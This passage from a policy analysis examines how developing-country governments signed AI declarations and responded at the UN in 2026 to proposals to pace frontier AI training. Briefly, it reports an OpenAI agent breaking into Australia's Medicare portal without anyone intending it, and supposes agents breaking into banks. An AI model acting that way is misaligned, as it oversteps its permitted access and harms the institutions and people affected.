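| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | UN members, without a vote | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | No | Yes | Weak |
| Panel and Dialogue resolution, August 2025 | UN members, without a vote | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries and two organisations | No | No | Weak | No |
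| Geneva co-chairs' summary, July 2026 | 163 delegations attended, none signed | No | No | Yes | Weak |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | 37 countries by the end of July | No | No | Weak | Yes, through membership |

Some of these codings are debatable. The Seoul ministers wrote "severe" rather than "catastrophic", and a generous reader might give the American resolution some credit for mentioning accidents. Recoding either text would not affect the column on limits, where the only entry other than "No" is a sentence that a voluntary code would satisfy.

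Only the two smallest groups of signatories recognised catastrophic risk, and no later text did so. This counts only weakly against the defenders of frontier limits, because the UN resolutions are mainly about development, and a diplomat negotiating a text on training courses and data centres has little reason to bring up human extinction. Excluding military AI also removed some of the most dangerous uses from the discussion.

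### How much a signature proves

A long list of signatories to a declaration like Bletchley is poor evidence of what they believe. A government gives up nothing by signing, so even one that doubts the danger may sign to please the host. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose 30% of invited governments take catastrophic risk seriously, and 95% of those sign, along with 80% of the others. Then 34% of the signatories take the risk seriously, hardly more than the 30% among all the governments invited. If the text had instead obliged each signatory to cap its own training runs, and only 30% of the first group and 2% of the second had signed, about 87% of that much shorter list would take the risk seriously.

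Adoption without a vote is even weaker evidence of support. It means that no government objected strongly enough to ask for a vote, and a small delegation may not have read the draft closely. Sponsoring a resolution takes slightly more effort, but at least 70 countries appear on both the American and Chinese sponsor lists, which suggests that many governments will sponsor almost any resolution they find agreeable.

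British officials led the drafting at Bletchley, and American and Chinese diplomats wrote the first versions of the two 2024 resolutions, so the wording partly reflects what those governments wanted developing countries to endorse. The Group of 77's own statements are better evidence of its priorities. In the UN's summaries of the Iraqi and Uruguayan speeches, the group asks for capacity, inclusion and respect for sovereignty. It neither asks for protection from catastrophe nor claims a right to train frontier models.

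Many governments had no opportunity to sign the texts that mention catastrophic harm. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined a sample of seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul statements and the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of the seven, while every G7 member had joined them all. This is good evidence for the authority claim. It also means that the absence of those 118 countries doesn't show that they doubt the danger. Some of them, such as Bhutan, Fiji and Laos, have since signed the New Delhi or WAICO texts, but those texts don't mention catastrophic harm.

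Developing countries got some request for capacity into every text, whether Britain, the United States, China or India led the drafting. The request is probably sincere, because repetition across so many drafters is better evidence than any single signature. The request for a say is nearly as consistent, and 117 countries backed it when the United States forced a vote.

These governments do not reject limits on principle. In February 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further talks on them. Such a treaty would mostly restrain other countries' armies. Similarly, for most developing countries, a limit that applied to the leading AI developers first would mostly restrain foreign companies.

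The signatures therefore support a narrower claim than either side usually makes. If a minister from India or Kenya dismisses catastrophic risk as a foreign invention, a defender of safety limits can quote the Bletchley Declaration, which both countries signed, but signing it was not consent to a treaty. Critics can quote the "equal opportunities" clause, but the United States also agreed to it, and that agreement is not generally understood to give Pakistan a right to frontier chips.

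The lack of any accepted limit also does not mean that developing countries refused one, because none of the drafts would have capped or slowed training. The leading states showed little interest in proposing such a limit. Pacing became a serious diplomatic proposal only in September 2026, after governments had finished all ten texts.

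## What developing countries said once a slowdown was proposed, from September 2026

World leaders met at the UN General Assembly in the week of 21 September 2026, soon after the heads of several leading AI companies had backed pacing. Developing countries now had an actual proposal for a slowdown to respond to. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that on 22 September António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" in a farewell address and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Pakistan responded most directly to the idea of a slowdown, taking pacing seriously but warning against gatekeeping. Most other developing countries whose speeches drew attention talked about technology or about who writes the rules.

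Interest in AI had grown. Dunya News reports that Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate, said 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the UN's technology envoy later put the number at 135, up from three in 2017. But a leader can raise AI without taking a position on frontier training.

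### Nigeria and Argentina

Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivered the week's best-known line against alarm about AI: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) describes this as pushing back against a risk-first approach. The speech, which Shettima read for President Bola Tinubu, has only two paragraphs on AI, and neither mentions regulation, pacing or limits (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026).

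Shettima compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. The comparison works for misuse but not for loss of control, as when OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal without anyone at the company intending it.

Other parts of the speech are more favourable to limits. Shettima warned that no country can fully protect itself from dangers that persist abroad, including cyberattacks, which is close to the argument from shared exposure. Nigeria is also working towards net-zero emissions by 2060, and wants an energy transition that reflects historical responsibility and comes with finance and technology. If it treated AI the same way, it might accept a limit that bound the leading countries first and paid the others, but this is only an inference from its climate policy.

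Nigeria has a good reason to dislike delay. Dunya News cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade under the right conditions. If the gain came evenly, delaying all of it by a year would leave output about 0.4% lower each year than without the delay. A limit on frontier training would probably delay only part of the gain, since existing models can already do much of the work. The World Bank is far more hopeful. It thinks AI could let developing countries achieve a century's worth of development in a decade, and on that view a year's delay would be a large loss. But the Bank's forecast depends on closing gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, which would hold Nigeria back however fast frontier models advanced.

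Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the Assembly that government control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", and promised not to regulate preemptively. He also said that prudence does not mean fear, according to Política Argentina's *Milei desafió las regulaciones sobre IA* (2026).

Milei's complaint differs from ladder-pulling because he distrusts state control in general, and would presumably dislike even a rule that bound only American companies. He also wants those companies' business. CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026) reports that he said Argentina had the minerals, energy and talent to compete at every stage of the industry, and that he offered tax benefits and limited liability to companies that operate AI agents. OpenAI and an Argentine energy company had already signed a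 letter of intent in October 2025 for a data centre project worth up to $25 billion. If the United States capped training on its own soil, Argentina could gain by hosting companies that wanted to avoid the cap.

Milei's offer could also harm other developing countries. Mia Mottley of Barbados wants AI companies to pay when their agents break into a bank. If such a company operated from Argentina under limited liability, the bank might bear much of the loss.

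### India's claim to its own models

India made the clearest claim to a right to build AI. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, asserted "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deciding how to deploy them, Jahangir and Hendrix report. He did not say whether that right covers frontier models, so it is unclear which limits India could accept.

Training the mid-sized model in the earlier cost table takes about 6×10^24 operations. A limit starting at 10^26 would let India train it and several larger models, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which has a much lower cap, would forbid it. So India could assert this right and still support a limit near today's frontier. It could also support a slowdown by the leaders, which would not restrict its own developers.

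If Jaishankar meant a right to build models as strong as anyone's, any cap would conflict with that right unless the cap let followers catch up. India has more reason than most late developers to claim such a right, because it has some prospect of reaching the frontier. It also hopes to supply AI to other countries. Jaishankar said that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South, and a country that plans to sell its models abroad has a commercial as well as a developmental reason to resist limits on building them.

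### A role in the rules, or a supply of technology

The Democratic Republic of Congo, South Africa and Bangladesh all complained of exclusion, but the same offer would not satisfy all three.

Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, so that the digital divide would not become an AI divide. A frontier limit that came with a reliable supply of models and skills would meet those requests. In his quoted remarks, Rahman did not demand to help write the limit.

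South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" for developing and using AI. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI and a proposed fund for building AI capacity. Her foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", Dunya News reports. Wagner's objection counts against the defence that countries can share in AI by using other people's models. But a country can design technology without training frontier models, for example by adapting an open model into a service that its own engineers control.

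Suminwa and Lamola both linked AI to their countries' minerals. Congo mines about three quarters of the world's cobalt, and Lamola wanted more of Africa's minerals processed on the continent. These supplies give the two governments some bargaining power, though probably less than they would like, because most cobalt goes into batteries and a chip factory needs very little of it. The Netherlands has much more power over frontier training because the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines is based there.

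### A convention that every state helps to write

Mottley made the simplest form of the authority claim, saying that AI will affect every state and must therefore have "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". This requirement covers how governments make the rules but not how strict they should be. A treaty banning large training runs could meet it if Barbados had a real part in the negotiations.

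Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI and said that a common legal framework was long overdue. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, was more specific and suggested exploring a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

In a framework convention, countries first agree on principles and create institutions, then negotiate specific obligations in agreements called protocols. Late developers would benefit from this order, because they would be members before anyone drafted a limit. Joining would also require little of them at first. But the obligations may come slowly or not at all. Governments adopted the framework treaty on the ozone layer in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, but needed five years to agree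 on the Kyoto Protocol and another eight to bring it into force. If the largest AI training runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would be 16 times larger after two years and about 1,000 times larger after five.

Balakrishnan thought it "too late to call for a halt", because of the rivalry between the United States and China and the money that companies with frontier models stand to make. He was predicting what the two countries would accept, and did not argue that a halt would be unfair to latecomers. His prediction also does not rule out slowing development. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and an international body with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

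OpenAI and Anthropic have each voluntarily held back some training, but neither decision was binding on rivals, so Balakrishnan may still be right about a halt that covers everyone.

In a conversation the day before the speech, Balakrishnan said that China had missed the industrial revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation and unequal treaties, and had no intention of missing AI. If Chinese leaders see it that way, they are likely to regard an American request to stop as another unequal treaty, even if the Americans stop too.

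Singapore is one of the world's richest countries, so its views are weak evidence of what developing countries want. But Balakrishnan shared Mottley's concern about authority, saying a lasting agreement must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without the best models or the most money.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

While other leaders were preparing their speeches, 22 had already signed a joint statement, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finland and Norway launched it on 21 September. The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. They asked for three things:

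1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

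Mandatory testing would be a frontier limit if a government could block a model that failed. But the leaders addressed their request for testing to companies, and did not say who would make the tests compulsory or what would happen if a model failed. Testing before deployment would also not cover internal models like the one in the Medicare breach. The proposed institution would call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but it has no stated power to stop anyone. Garekar describes the statement as calling for binding international oversight, which is stronger than the statement's own word, "explore".

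The signatories did not ask for a slowdown. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, came closer in the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), when he said the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control.

Five members of the Group of 77 signed at the launch: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye, which are outside the group but poorer than the European signatories, also signed. This is probably the closest that leaders of developing countries have come to endorsing a frontier limit. The leaders also respond to part of the effect claim by saying they want to reduce the risks "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. No leader from the United States or China, whose governments have power over the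 leading developers, signed at the launch.

Support was narrower than at Bletchley in 2023. Of the 11 Group of 77 countries that signed there, only Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined the new call at its launch. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria were among the eight that did not. They may have objected to the firmer wording or had too little time to consider it, since the organisers left the statement open for others to join. By 20 November, 32 states had signed. Even if all 12 newcomers belonged to the Group of 77, only 17 of its more than 130 members would have signed, or about one in eight.

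South Africa and Türkiye each signed the call and also asked for a larger international role in writing the rules. Their wish for a say was compatible with support for bringing the leading companies under control.

### Bridgetown, 23 November

Barbados and the UN invited about 150 people to Bridgetown for a one-day summit on AI safety. At its close, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a framework for managing AI's risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could put these into practice, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*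 (2026).

That deadline is ambitious, but the framework would not bind anyone. According to Global Issues, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that it was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military AI off the agenda. Guterres went further, saying that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", but he did not propose a specific limit on their pace.

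Developing countries do need safety systems. According to a World Bank report that Gill cited, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have only six. A poor country could therefore agree to every proposed standard and still have no team to respond if an AI agent broke into its tax office.

The summit's formal statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power.

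By a rough calculation, a regional pool of 1,000 rented chips would cost about $17.5 million a year at the price and speed assumed in the earlier examples, or a little over $1 million for each of 15 countries. It would perform about 1.3×10^25 operations a year, enough to train two mid-sized models from scratch if nobody used the chips for anything else. Matching the largest known training runs of 2025 would take the pool about 40 years. It would therefore support public services and research without bringing its members anywhere near the frontier, and a well-drafted frontier limit would not restrict it.

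Mottley asked more broadly that every country have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also reported that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* (2026) reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the call that Finland itself had sponsored with Norway.

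Emmanuel Macron told the summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate Paris call. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), which contains its text, gives the shared aim as AI that is safe, secure, useful and "widely available to all". Both texts combine safety with access, which governments had mostly kept apart in the declarations and resolutions they agreed before the summer.

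### How many governments oppose limits

The table covers the 12 Group of 77 members whose leaders made one of these statements or signed the Finnish and Norwegian call at its launch.

| Government | Position on frontier limits | Asked for a say in AI rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Opposes regulating in advance | No |
| Nigeria | None stated; rejects "paranoia" | No, though it demands permanent African seats on the Security Council |
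| India | None stated; claims each nation's right to its own models | No |
| Bangladesh | None stated | No |
| DR Congo | None stated | Yes |
| Barbados | Wants regulation, strictness unstated | Yes |
| Pakistan | Open to pacing without gatekeeping | Yes |
| Singapore | Signed the call; thinks a halt comes too late | Yes |
| South Africa | Signed the call | Yes |
| Bahrain, Kenya, United Arab Emirates | Signed the call | Not separately |

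Only Argentina rejects limits in principle, or at least limits imposed before any harm occurs. Seven governments favour some control over frontier AI, although none of them has agreed to a cap on its own training. The other four stated no position. Five governments asked for a say in the rules, and four of them also favour control.

The result depends on how one reads India and Nigeria. If both meant to oppose limits, three countries would be against and seven in favour, but the three would have more than four times as many people as the seven, mainly because of India. India's position would also matter more than Bahrain's in any negotiation, because India might one day train a model large enough for the limit to apply.

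A dozen governments are also a small and unrepresentative sample. Journalists choose quotable speeches, so strong opinions are probably over-represented. About 120 other members of the Group of 77 are missing from the table. Some of them raised AI at the Assembly, and some may have signed the call later. If the count of 135 is right, at least 58 of the UN's 193 members did not raise AI. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Neither side can fairly claim the support of the silent governments, which may be undecided, uninterested or waiting to see a draft.

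### Leaders, ministries and the public

A speech at the UN is also an imperfect guide to a government's policy. Tinubu's government signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which recognise catastrophic or severe risks from AI, before Shettima dismissed paranoia on Tinubu's behalf in 2026. In 2025, Shettima had told the Assembly that AI should stand for "Africa Included", according to the UN's summary of that speech. A government can take a risk seriously and still resent being told to fear it, so these positions do not strictly contradict each other. But a negotiator who relied on the 2026 speech alone would expect more resistance from Nigeria than its signatures suggest.

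India's ministries have likewise done more on safety than Jaishankar's remarks suggest. The government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. In November 2025, its technology ministry issued guidelines that relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. The officials who wrote them might accept shared tests but still resist a binding cap.

Public opinion may differ from both. In 2025 researchers from the University of Melbourne and KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in advanced ones. The researchers asked about regulation in general, well before the debate over pacing, and online surveys in poorer countries tend to miss people without reliable internet access. The findings give some reason to doubt that Milei's hostility to early rules is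 widely shared, but they don't show whether voters in Lagos or Dhaka would want the leading companies to slow down.
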